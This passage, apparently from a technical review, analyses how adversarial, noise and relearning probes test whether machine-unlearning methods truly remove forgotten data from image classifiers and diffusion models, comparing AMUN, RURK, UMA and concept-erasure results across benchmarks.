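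The description could also mean that the attack looks for the most recognisable copies and training raises the loss on "airplane". This would explain the PGD-10 result equally well, because the network would be almost certain about such copies and the penalty would have little effect, but it would not explain the PGD-1 result. PGD-1's random start has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value, less than the 0.03 of the Gaussian copies, and under this reading its step would make the airplane easier to recognise. PGD-1 should then have caused less forgetting than noise, but it caused more than twice as much.

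If the first reading is right, the noise version and the gradient versions differ in both penalty and perturbation. The missing control would train the network to assign a random wrong label to copies with added Gaussian noise.

A fair comparison would use the same penalty throughout and tune λ and τ separately for each attack, along with PGD's step size and number of steps, on images outside the final forget set. τ needs separate tuning because 0.03 is a standard deviation for noise and a maximum for FGSM and PGD. The comparison would calculate each run's gap against its own retrained model before averaging, over many more than three seeds. It would also measure residual knowledge around every version with all three probes, because testing with only one attack would favour the version trained on that attack.

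### AMUN: training on copies that fool the network

Adversarial Machine Unlearning (AMUN) uses a gradient attack differently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, look for the nearest copy that the original model gets wrong and train the model to keep getting it wrong. The version in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 has the title *Not All Wrong is Bad*. The method works as follows:

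1. Run PGD-50 on a forgotten image within a small Euclidean distance, accepting any wrong label.
2. If the label does not change, double the distance and try again.
3. Keep the first copy that gets a wrong label, together with that label.
4. Train the original model for ten more epochs on the retain set, the forget set with its correct labels, and the copies with their wrong labels.

An unlearning method can keep the forget set with its correct labels because a retrained model usually labels an unseen image correctly, only with less confidence than an image it trained on. If an airplane image keeps the label "airplane" while a nearly identical copy is labelled "bird", the decision boundary has to pass between them, which lowers the model's confidence in the "airplane" label. The model already labels the copy "bird", so the rest of its behaviour changes little.

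Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used AMUN to make ResNet-18 networks unlearn a random tenth of their CIFAR-10 training images. Test accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 94.3% for retraining. A strong membership inference attack scored 50.2 at distinguishing the forgotten images from test images, where 50 is random guessing.

One of the AMUN controls replaced each adversarial copy with a random point at the same distance and gave it the same wrong label. Test accuracy fell further than with AMUN, especially when training did not include the retain set. This supports the explanation of PGD-1 above, since a wrong label did more damage on a random copy than on one that already fooled the network. The control measured only test accuracy, so it does not show whether random copies produce better or worse forgetting than adversarial ones.

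### Attack strength in AMUN

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also replaced PGD-50 with a variant of FGSM and tuned the training settings again for it. The variant computes the gradient once and moves the image in that direction until its label changes. If this fails, it adds a small random perturbation and starts again. In another test, they kept PGD-50 but took the copies from a separately trained network. They planned 27 runs for each method, from three original networks, three forget sets and three repetitions. The average gaps, which include a stronger membership attack than the one used for RURK, were:

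| Share of data deleted | Retain set available | PGD-50 | FGSM variant | PGD-50 on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.33 | 1.81 | 1.15 |
| 10% | No | 1.94 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| 50% | No | 2.51 | 3.29 | 6.70 |

PGD-50 on the network itself did best in all four settings. The FGSM variant had slightly higher test accuracy in three of them but was worse overall. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues think this is mainly because its copies were further from the original images than PGD's, which was true for more than 96% of images.

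The AMUN paper states that AMUN with the weaker attack still outperforms earlier methods, but this is true in only three of the four settings. With half the data deleted and the retain set available, SalUn, which gives forgotten images random labels and updates only the most relevant weights, had a gap of 1.36, compared with 1.81 for AMUN with the weaker attack. Copies from another network did worse than all the earlier methods in the last setting, where the largest gap among those methods was 5.13.

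These results are consistent with the RURK ablation, because the two methods use attack strength differently. AMUN stops at the first copy that gets a wrong label, so a stronger attack finds a closer copy, whereas RURK fixes the perturbation size, so a stronger attack finds a copy with a more confident wrong label, which probably weakens the training signal. AMUN's attack is also untargeted, since it accepts any wrong label. Its success is therefore evidence for using gradients, but not for the advantage of targeted attacks that Hsu and colleagues describe.

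The older *Boundary Unlearning* uses FGSM only to find a wrong label, then trains the network on the unaltered photograph with that label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found this unstable in their tests. With half the data deleted, test accuracy fell to 50% when the retain set was available. Without the retain set, it stayed near 95%, but the network still recognised every forgotten image. The wrong label contradicts what the network has learned about the photograph, whereas AMUN gives the wrong label to an altered copy that the network already classifies that way.

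AMUN also has a theoretical bound on the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models after one training step. The bound assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. It is smaller when the adversarial copies are close to the originals, when they also fool the retrained model, and when the network's output changes slowly with its input. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that adversarial examples transfer more easily between smoother networks, so the last two conditions go together.

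Hsu and colleagues compare RURK to adversarial training in reverse and ask whether adversarial training makes unlearning harder. AMUN's results offer some evidence that it does. When AMUN deleted 10% of CIFAR-10 from adversarially trained networks, its average gap was 1.02 with the retain set and 3.57 without it, compared with 0.62 and 1.94 for ordinary networks. These results cover only one unlearning method, so they don't establish that the effect is general.

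Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not measure residual knowledge, so it is unknown whether AMUN lowers it. A PGD probe aimed at wrong labels would probably give AMUN a low ratio even if information remained, because AMUN trains the network to mislabel the kind of perturbed copy that PGD finds. Gaussian noise would be a more independent test.

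## PGD aimed at the forgotten label

The Unlearning Mapping Attack (UMA) from the RUB benchmark by Xuan and Li runs PGD towards the forgotten label instead of a wrong one.

Write o for the original model. UMA minimises D(m(x′), o(x)), the difference between the unlearned model's output on the perturbed image and the original model's output on the unaltered one. After a random start, each step is

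xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α·sign(∇D(m(xₜ), o(x))),

followed by clipping to the pixel range and, for classifiers, a return to within ε of x.

For classifiers, Xuan and Li suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the two models give label j the probabilities o_j and m_j, then

D = Σ_j o_j·log(o_j/m_j).

When the original model is almost certain of the correct label y, every term except the one for y nearly vanishes. The remaining term is −log m_y, the cross-entropy loss on the forgotten label, so UMA is almost the same as PGD targeted at that label. The attacker has both models, but RUB's original models labelled at least 99.96% of the forgotten images correctly, so an attacker who knew the labels would hardly need the original model.

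### Deleting whole classes

The classification tests use ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes). Xuan and Li deleted a tenth of the classes in each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means the airplanes. They let PGD change each pixel value by at most 8/255 or 16/255 and ran each unlearning method with ten random seeds.

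Hsu and colleagues tested five methods. Fine-tuning, which they call GD, continues training on the retain set, and l1-sparse does the same with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set. Random labelling trains the network on the forgotten images with wrong labels, and SalUn does so while changing only the most relevant weights. The table gives forget accuracy in per cent, before and after UMA at 8/255.

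| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.55 → 99.96 | 0.48 → 99.28 | 79.01 → 99.99 |
| l1-sparse | 0 → 98.30 | 1.30 → 99.77 | 45.99 → 99.99 |
| Influence unlearning | 8.76 → 99.12 | 53.37 → 99.93 | 94.44 → 99.99 |
| Random labelling | 0 → 5.82 | 3.20 → 51.53 | 2.09 → 99.78 |
| SalUn | 0 → 7.13 | 4.13 → 61.57 | 5.95 → 99.98 |

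On CIFAR-10, l1-sparse and SalUn look equally successful without an attack, since neither network classifies any forgotten airplane correctly. Under the UMA attack, one classifies 98% of them correctly and the other 7%. This is the clearest case in RUB of an attack revealing a difference that forget accuracy misses.

SalUn's 7.13% has a standard deviation of 9.59 points. A percentage cannot fall below zero, so some runs must have been far above the average and others close to zero. Doubling the limit to 16/255 raised the average to 26.87%, with a standard deviation of 16.39 points. Random labelling reached 26.64%, so the table gives no reason to prefer either method. The original model's accuracy is reported without a standard deviation, which suggests that all ten runs started from the same network. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original training seed usually mattered more than the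 randomness in unlearning, so the true spread may be wider.

Xuan and Li observe that robustness drops as the data become more complex. Two other differences may contribute to the Tiny-ImageNet results. They ran SalUn for ten epochs on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but with a learning rate of 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0015 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the unlearning was probably gentler on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet images also have four times as many pixel values, which doubles the maximum Euclidean length of a perturbation limited to 8/255 per value, from 1.7 to 3.5. Neither difference explains the rise from 7% on CIFAR-10 to 62% on CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images and SalUn's learning rate was higher on CIFAR-100.

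### Deleting single images

The results are very different for sample unlearning, where the retrained model still learns every class from other images:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.78 → 99.98 | 72.72 → 99.92 | 60.17 → 99.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.02 → 99.98 | 96.44 → 99.96 | 85.42 → 99.99 |
| l1-sparse | 95.76 → 99.98 | 90.10 → 99.98 | 61.71 → 99.99 |
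| Influence unlearning | 97.92 → 99.98 | 99.20 → 100 | 94.85 → 99.97 |
| Random labelling | 91.88 → 99.96 | 86.04 → 99.98 | 72.88 → 99.99 |
| SalUn | 93.48 → 100 | 88.72 → 99.94 | 66.99 → 99.99 |

UMA removes a difference between the fine-tuned and retrained models that is visible without the attack. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned model recognised 96% of the unaltered forgotten images and the retrained model 73%, a strong sign that the fine-tuned model still retained information about them. After the attack, the two models' rates differ by 0.04 percentage points.

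The membership inference attack in RUB is no more useful here. The retrained CIFAR-10 model was not trained on any of the forgotten images, but the attack wrongly classified 86% of them as training images before UMA and 98% after.

### Why UMA separates the models in one setting only

If a network has learned a label, a perturbation aimed at that label can be enough to make the network output it, even for an image it has never seen. In sample unlearning on Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model had never seen the forgotten images and mislabelled 39.83% of them. UMA reduced that to 0.03%.

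The linear classifier from earlier shows how this hides differences. At a limit of 8/255, a gradient step can raise its score by 0.77, so the attack succeeds on every image with a starting score above −0.77. If model m gives a forgotten airplane a score of 0.3 and model a gives it −0.2, UMA makes both models classify it as "airplane". The attack would separate the two models only at limits between 0 and 0.008, where m classifies the image as an airplane and a does not. The smallest limit in RUB is about four times 0.008.

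In class unlearning, the retrained model never learns to use the output for the deleted class. A ResNet computes the score for "airplane" by multiplying the features in its last hidden layer, h, by a set of weights w and adding a constant called the bias. When it trains on an image of another class and gives "airplane" the probability p, the update is

w ← w − η·p·h,

where η is the learning rate. The features are never negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero before this layer. Apart from weight decay, a routine that shrinks all weights towards zero, no training step therefore raises any of the airplane weights. The score probably ends up so low for every combination of features that no small change to the pixels can lift it above the other nine.

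Fine-tuning applies the same update to a network that has already learned to recognise airplanes. On images of other classes, p is close to zero, so the airplane weights hardly change and UMA can still use them. Random labelling and SalUn train on airplane images, where p starts close to 1 and h contains the features typical of airplanes, so the updates directly reduce the weights on those features. This would explain why the two methods resist UMA best on CIFAR-10.

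On this account, UMA after class unlearning mainly tests whether the output for the deleted class still works. A working output is a kind of leftover information, since a correctly retrained network has no such output, but it doesn't show that m retains information about the forgotten photographs. A useful control would steer photographs of cats towards "airplane" in the same networks. If the networks classified nearly all the cats as airplanes too, the 99.96% for fine-tuning would not depend on the forgotten images. RUB's classification results include no such control.

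### Is every renewed recognition a failure?

Xuan and Li conclude from the sample unlearning results that even retraining "lacks sufficient robustness", because an attacker can make the model recognise the images again. They add that retraining performs best, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 random labelling allowed slightly less recognition, 99.96% against 99.98% for retraining, and a difference this small can't support a ranking.

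Their conclusion follows from their definition of robust unlearning, which requires the unlearned model's output to stay at least a set distance from the original model's output for every forgotten image and every perturbation within the limit. But they also define unlearning as matching a retrained model, and in sample unlearning no model can meet both definitions. The retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 94% of the unperturbed forgotten images, so it already fails the robustness requirement.

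A model that did meet the requirement would have to mislabel every forgotten image and its whole neighbourhood, which risks the Streisand effect.

The stricter view makes sense when the aim is to suppress content. If a classifier must never identify a particular person, it makes no difference whether recognition returns because of old training data or because the attacker's perturbation supplied the label. But the remedy is then a classifier that resists adversarial images in general, which more thorough deletion would not provide. To determine whether the deleted data left a trace, the relevant comparison is with a retrained model. Hsu and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe UMA as a study of how perturbations affect the unlearned model itself, while their own aim is to tell that model apart from a retrained one.

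### A ratio with nothing to divide by

The retrained model's zeros are informative in RUB, but they make the denominator of the residual knowledge ratio zero. If even an attack aimed at the forgotten label cannot produce that label, noise and attacks towards wrong labels are very unlikely to do so.

Hsu and colleagues plot the ratio for class unlearning anyway, but they do not state how they handled zero denominators, and that choice would decide the result. One common method is to add 1 to both counts for each image. The ratio would then be 101 for an airplane that RURK recognises and 1 for one that it doesn't. RURK recognised about 13% of the unaltered airplanes, so it would average about 14, while EU-k, which recognised none, would average 1. If images with a zero denominator were left out instead, there would be no images left to average.

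Neither rule supports Hsu and colleagues' statement that RURK suppresses residual knowledge better than EU-k, at least for unaltered images. The curves could still be defined at larger perturbations if their retrained model sometimes predicts "airplane". That is possible because the small CIFAR-5 models in their main experiments started from a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, including airplanes. If the class experiment used the same set-up, its "retrained" model is a fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning is the method that UMA reversed most completely on CIFAR-10.

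The relearning times also suggest this. The small CIFAR-5 reference model needed one epoch to relearn the deleted class, while the CIFAR-10 model, which started from scratch, needed 12.67 on average. The datasets differ too much in size for this comparison to be conclusive. Hsu and colleagues published class unlearning curves only for small CIFAR-5, where the denominator is most likely to be above zero.

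Reporting the two shares side by side, as RUB does, avoids the division altogether. For l1-sparse on CIFAR-10 they are 98.30% and 0%.

### FGSM and PGD that lower accuracy

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) also reports FGSM and PGD results after class unlearning. Its method, DAMP, compares the average features of the deleted class with those of the remaining classes. It then edits the weights so that each layer responds less to what distinguishes the deleted class, with stronger edits in deeper layers. The paper reports zero forget accuracy for DAMP under both attacks and treats this as a sign of robustness.

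They do not state the perturbation size, the number of steps or the direction of the attacks, but the results reveal some of this. The accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 9,000 retained and 1,000 forgotten images, which fits the CIFAR-10 test set with one class deleted. They used three network designs, and only the small five-layer one was accurate enough on unaltered images to match all the results.

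| Model | Retained classes, FGSM | Retained classes, PGD | Forgotten class, FGSM | Forgotten class, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Retrained | 80.2% | 66.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Distillation (KDU) | 80.3% | 63.9% | 32.4% | 14.6% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 64.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SalUn | 80.2% | 63.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Logit masking | 82.0% | 65.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DAMP | 81.9% | 65.1% | 0% | 0% |

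(KDU trains the network to spread its predictions evenly over all labels when it receives a forgotten image.)

The original network's accuracy on the retained classes averaged 89.6% without an attack, so both attacks lower accuracy and PGD lowers it more. The same holds for the forgotten class, where KDU recognised 32.4% of images under FGSM and 14.6% under PGD. An attack steered towards the forgotten label would have raised that figure as it grew stronger, so these attacks drive the network away from the correct label. They were also milder than the PGD attack in the Torchattacks benchmark, which reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 0%.

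An attack like this cannot expose forgotten knowledge in a network that already mislabels every forgotten image, because there are no correct labels to remove. The zero scores under attack repeat the result on unaltered images. The only exception is SSD, which recognised one image out of 1,000 under FGSM, perhaps because the large step overshot on a curved loss. The attacks do test how well the network keeps its accuracy on the retained classes. Hatami and colleagues write that DAMP comes closer to the retrained model on those classes than other methods do, but under FGSM, SalUn was within 0.02 percentage points of it and DAMP was 1.8 points away.

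Logit masking can produce a zero without any forgetting. It leaves the network unchanged and sets the deleted class's score to minus infinity whenever the network is used. Its results are almost identical to DAMP's. UMA would also fail against it, because no perturbation can raise a score of minus infinity.

Less extreme changes to the output layer have a similar effect. Hatami and colleagues found that several unlearning methods strongly lower the bias of the deleted class. In the linear example, lowering the bias by 1 would leave the weights that recognise airplanes unchanged but reduce a forgotten airplane's score from 0.2 to −0.8. No perturbation within 8/255 could then restore its label, because such a perturbation can raise the score by at most 0.77.

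### Tests inside the network

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that information is gone from its hidden layers. They show how to construct, for any model, a second one with identical outputs on every input. The second model's last hidden layer also holds all the features of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that layer, can recover whatever it could have recovered from the original.

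The proof also covers noise, FGSM and PGD. If two models give the same output on every input, they also give the same output on every perturbed image and have the same gradients with respect to the pixels. UMA would take the same steps on both. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a failed attack cannot rule out information stored inside the model.

A retrained model is even more important as a control for a probe of the hidden layers than for an attack. A network trained without airplanes may still have features that separate them from everything else, learned from birds and ships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare each method's probe results with those of five retrained networks instead of with zero. They used 14 methods to make small networks forget the digit 3 or one class of clothing pictures. Almost every method, including simply deleting the class's output,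 brought forget accuracy to 0.6% or less. But none of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. The class was easier to relearn from the hidden features than in the retrained networks after gradient-based methods, and harder after edits similar to DAMP's.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test whether the deleted class can return without any images. Their procedure has four steps:

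1. Generate random vectors of the kind that the last layer receives as input.
2. Let the last layer label them. Keep the most confident ones with their labels.
3. Give the least confident ones the label of the deleted class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors, then test the network on real images.

Three of their methods also appear in RUB. The table lists forget accuracy both after this relearning and under UMA at 8/255.

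| Model | CIFAR-10, UMA | CIFAR-10, relearning | CIFAR-100, UMA | CIFAR-100, relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 32.7% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.96% | 32.0% | 99.28% | 33.5% |
| Random labelling | 5.82% | 71.6% | 51.53% | 81.9% |
| SalUn | 7.13% | 80.9% | 61.57% | 35.7% |

The retrained model's results support the explanation based on the output layer. UMA never makes the model predict the deleted class, but retraining the last layer lets it correctly classify about a third of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and almost half on CIFAR-100. Its features can separate the class even though they were learned without any examples of it, so a score of zero under UMA does not mean that the features are uninformative.

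On CIFAR-10, UMA and relearning rank the three methods differently. Fine-tuning does worst under UMA but matches the retrained model under relearning. Random labelling and SalUn nearly withstand UMA but recover most of the class under relearning. The update rule above would produce this pattern. Random labelling and SalUn suppress the airplane output, which blocks UMA, but they may leave the airplane features grouped together, and a new last layer can use them. Fine-tuning leaves the output intact, so UMA succeeds whether or not the features have changed.

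The comparison is limited because the networks differ. Dehghani and colleagues used ResNet-18, and their fine-tuning was more thorough: forget accuracy was 0% on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 20.55% on the forget set in RUB. SalUn also does not fit this pattern on CIFAR-100, where relearning recovered less from it than from the retrained model. The result for fine-tuning is more consistent, since on all three image collections UMA restored more than 99% of the forgotten images, while relearning recovered no more of the class on average than from the retrained model.

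Dehghani and colleagues take the retrained control into account with a score that combines two quantities. If R_f is the gain in forget accuracy and R_r is 1 minus the loss in accuracy on the retained classes, the score is

2·R_f·R_r/(R_f + R_r).

From this they subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. For CIFAR-10 they report the largest difference among the ten classes: +0.75 for a method called DELETE, +0.55 for SalUn and +0.18 for fine-tuning. A maximum over ten classes tends to be positive even when the average difference is zero, so a second retrained network would probably also score above zero. The +0.18 for fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence. DELETE's result is much stronger evidence because its forget accuracy rose from 0% to an average of 95%.

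Yong and colleagues tried relearning with real data. They fine-tuned class-unlearned CIFAR-10 networks on five forgotten images and counted the epochs until the network recognised 90% of test images from the deleted class:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
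| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

(POUR-D is designed to change the hidden features, and Amnesiac gives the forgotten images other labels.)

SSD's 25 epochs would be hard to interpret without the retrained row for comparison. SSD and POUR-D clearly relearn the class faster than networks that never saw it, and they lose less accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB's speed is misleading, because a network with 0% accuracy on the retained classes may be giving the deleted label to almost everything. In the test by Dehghani and colleagues, SCRUB's average forget accuracy rose to 33.2%, about the same as the retrained model's.

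Relearning speed also does not follow from how similar the hidden features are to those of retrained networks. On the similarity scale that Yong and colleagues used, POUR-D scored 0.63 on the deleted class, SSD 0.60 and Amnesiac 0.09. Amnesiac's features were the least similar, yet it was the only method whose networks never relearned the class. Low similarity can come from damaged features as well as leftover ones.

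The results of the internal tests conflict with one another and with those of UMA, which may be partly because the training settings differed. Only Hatami and colleagues ran input attacks and internal tests in the same study, and their attacks pushed inputs away from the forgotten label. Running UMA, a relearning test and a similarity measure on the same unlearned networks, with the same ten retrained networks as controls, would show how much the results still conflict when the training is the same.

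## Image generators: optimised inputs and random noise

An image generator can output the forgotten picture itself, or a new picture of an object it should no longer be able to draw, and anyone can judge the result by looking at it. A classifier returns only a label, and a perturbed airplane photograph has to stay recognisable for that label to mean anything. The input to a generator can be anything that produces the forgotten picture, so Xuan and Li set no limit on it in their general definition of an attack on generators. The drawback is that an unrestricted input could itself contain the picture.

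### Filling in masked photographs

RUB's reconstruction test uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in the hidden parts of a photograph. Xuan and Li used two unlearning methods, SalUn and I2I, to make it forget 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, and kept 100 others as the retain set. The unlearned networks fill the gaps in forgotten photographs with grey or noise. UMA then adjusts the input with PGD until the output resembles what the original network produced from the same masked photograph.

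The main score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in a set of generated pictures with those in a set of real ones. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Network | Forgotten classes, no attack | UMA at 8/255 | UMA without limit | Retained classes, no attack | UMA at 8/255 | UMA without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103 | – | – | 96 | – | – |
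| I2I | 306 | 114 | 110 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| SalUn | 331 | 134 | 108 | 130 | 103 | 94 |

On the forgotten classes, UMA at 8/255 closed 95% of the FID gap to the original network for I2I and 87% for SalUn. FID compares whole sets of images, so a network could score well by filling every missing area with something plausible but wrong. Comparing individual images rules that out. UMA reduced the average difference between the unlearned and original networks' outputs from 7.6 to 0.3 brightness levels (out of 256) per pixel value for I2I, and from 18.5 to 1.6 for SalUn.

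The attack clearly restores the pictures, but their source is less clear. RUB has no retrained model for this task because, as Xuan and Li explain, retraining is usually impractical at this scale. A model retrained on the other 900 ImageNet classes would probably not fill the gap with grey. It could reconstruct much of an unfamiliar fish by continuing the surrounding colours and edges. Its FID on the forgotten classes might be closer to 103 than to 306 without any attack, so an FID of 114 after UMA does not show that the unlearned network kept anything specific to the deleted photographs.

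The input may also contain part of the picture the network is asked to produce. At 8/255, an 8-bit pixel value can take up to 17 levels, or about four bits. Even if the mask hid three quarters of a 224 × 224 photograph, changes to the visible quarter could encode up to about 19 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed copy of the picture. The network may not be able to use such a code, but UMA searches for inputs that produce the desired picture and uses that picture to guide every step.

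*TINA+* (2026) shows that this can happen in diffusion models, another type of image generator. It tests inversion, a search for a path through the generation process that ends in a given picture. Without constraints, the search could make even a randomly initialised model reconstruct the target. An untrained model stores no pictures, so the content must have come from the search. TINA+ therefore penalises paths that depart too far from the normal course of diffusion. RUB uses a different network and search, so this result does not prove that UMA's input supplies the picture there, but an untrained autoencoder would have been a useful control.

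RUB's results give another reason for caution, because UMA can evidently repair general damage from unlearning as well as bring back forgotten classes. It lowered SalUn's FID on retained photographs from 130 to 103, and to 94 without a limit, slightly better than the original network's 96. Xuan and Li nevertheless write that UMA does not significantly affect retained photographs.

### Adding noise while the picture forms

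RUB does not compare UMA with random noise on this task. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested random and optimised probes on the same erasure methods. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which starts from random noise and removes it over about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. Erasure methods change the network so that a prompt such as "a picture of a church" no longer produces a church.

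With the standard sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. The noise probe adds fresh Gaussian noise after every step, in larger amounts than ordinary samplers use. Later steps remove much of this noise, so it mainly changes which picture the model produces. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues combined six noise levels with four scaling factors to make 24 pictures. They kept the one that best matched the erased concept according to CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text.

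They compared this probe with two that use gradients. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for wording that makes the model produce the erased concept. Textual Inversion uses 100 example pictures to learn an artificial word for the concept. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a separate classifier recognised the erased object.

| Method | How it erases | Plain prompt | Noise | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual Inversion |
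|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits the layers that connect text and image | 4.4 | 21.9 | 26.8 | 71.2 |
| ESD-x | Retrains those layers | 3.6 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 65.9 |
| ESD-u | Retrains other parts of the network | 1.0 | 27.7 | 16.6 | 31.8 |
| RECE | Repeatedly removes text codes that restore the concept | 4.0 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 |
| Task Vector | Learns the concept better, then reverses that change | 2.2 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
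| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on pictures of the concept | 0.6 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| STEREO | Finds prompts that restore the concept and trains against them | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

Noise recovered more than UnlearnDiffAtk for ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE and Task Vector. It recovered more than both optimised probes, UnlearnDiffAtk and Textual Inversion, only for Task Vector, where its lead over UnlearnDiffAtk was less than one point and well within the reported variation. Textual Inversion recovered two to four times as much as noise for UCE, ESD-x and RECE.

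The low figures for gradient ascent and STEREO may not indicate precise forgetting, because those models generated recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts only 52% and 53% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE.

### Was the optimised attack strong enough?

Lu and colleagues limited UnlearnDiffAtk to 40 optimisation steps because it needs so much computation, while Xuan and Li allowed 100 when they ran it for RUB. Xuan and Li tested ESD on four objects that Lu and colleagues also used: churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The attack succeeded on 44% to 80% of prompts, depending on the object, averaging 62%. Lu and colleagues report 21% for ESD-x and 17% for ESD-u over a larger set of objects. The trained models and scoring may also differ, but a longer search could easily erase noise's lead of about ten points over UnlearnDiffAtk.

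Much of the recovery under noise also occurs with an ordinary sampler, which adds the standard amount of noise at each step. When Lu and colleagues used one, the classifier recognised the erased object in 18.3% of pictures for UCE, 20.6% for ESD-x and 13.8% for ESD-u. Stronger noise raised the UCE figure by only 3.6 percentage points. They do not state whether the ordinary sampler also had 24 attempts per prompt, so even this difference may be partly due to the number of attempts.

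Their theoretical argument for the probe is also weak. They conclude that, with added noise, the probability of generating the erased concept is above zero. But they assume that the model retains traces of the concept, and they don't estimate the probability, which could be as low as one in a trillion.

The conference version of the study adds a probe that is closer to PGD. Lu and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the concept in half-finished pictures and use its gradient to steer each generation step. They report that this revealed traces of the concept in models where the other probes had failed. The noise probe changes the same intermediate pictures at random, so it is better compared with this probe than with a rewritten prompt. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, and its gradient passes some of that information to the erased model.

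### One noisy picture or the best of 24

Noise looks less competitive in a larger comparison, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method. It used only prompts and random seeds for which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not. Its Concept Inversion probe, like Textual Inversion, learns an artificial word from example pictures, here 25. A combination counts as recovered if the success rate is at least 20 points above that of a random change inside the network.

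| Probe | Average success rate | Combinations recovered | Cat erased with ESD-x | Cat erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, one picture | 4% | 1 | – | – |
| Noise, best of 24 | 39% | 38 | 100% | 8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 42% | 42 | 95% | 45% |
| Concept Inversion | 66% | 56 | 68% | 89% |

Nearly all of the noise probe's success depends on having 24 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of the 24 would succeed 62% of the time. The actual figure of 39% is lower, as expected if some combinations almost never recover and others recover easily. Repeated attempts alone could therefore explain the result, without any benefit from varying the noise level.

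*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that erased concepts can return by chance when the user draws new starting noise, without optimising anything or interfering with the generation. The natural baseline for the noise probe would therefore be twenty-four ordinary images, each generated from different starting noise.

The cat results also show why one probe cannot replace the others. Noise brought the cat back in every test case with ESD-x, outperforming Concept Inversion, but in only 8% of cases with UCE, where Concept Inversion succeeded in 89%. Lu and colleagues found the same reversal between noise and UnlearnDiffAtk on these two methods, so it is probably not specific to cats.

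Other researchers now use the noise probe to evaluate new erasure methods. In *Unlearn in Context* (2026), it recovered erased celebrities 39.6% of the time after a standard method and 14.9% of the time after a version that erases each person in many different contexts. The lower rate shows better resistance to noise, but the cat erased with UCE also resisted noise and still came back easily with a learned word.

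Optimising the starting noise combines the two approaches. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) does this for models that turn noise into a picture in a single step, training the unlearning on starting noise that is especially likely to bring the concept back. Compared with training on random starting noise, this lowered the rate at which erased objects remained recognisable by a further 15%. Optimised noise was therefore more useful for training than random noise, though the gain for objects was modest.

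### Information supplied by the probe

Optimised probes have higher success rates, but they also give the erased model more information about the concept. Concept Inversion starts from 25 pictures of the concept. Shi and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk with the original model's picture for the same prompt and seed as the target. Textual Inversion was invented to teach a generator new objects from a few photographs, so its success with an erased church may come partly from teaching the model about churches again.

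Random noise contains no picture of a church. Information about the concept enters only through the prompt and the choice of the best picture, and choosing one picture from 24 supplies at most 4.6 bits. If the model produces a recognisable church from noise, nearly all of the detail must have come from the model. A lower recovery rate under noise can therefore be stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than a higher rate under an optimised probe. Recovery under noise does not show that the knowledge came from the deleted pictures, since a model retrained without churches might combine towers, arched windows and stone walls into something that a classifier accepts as a church.

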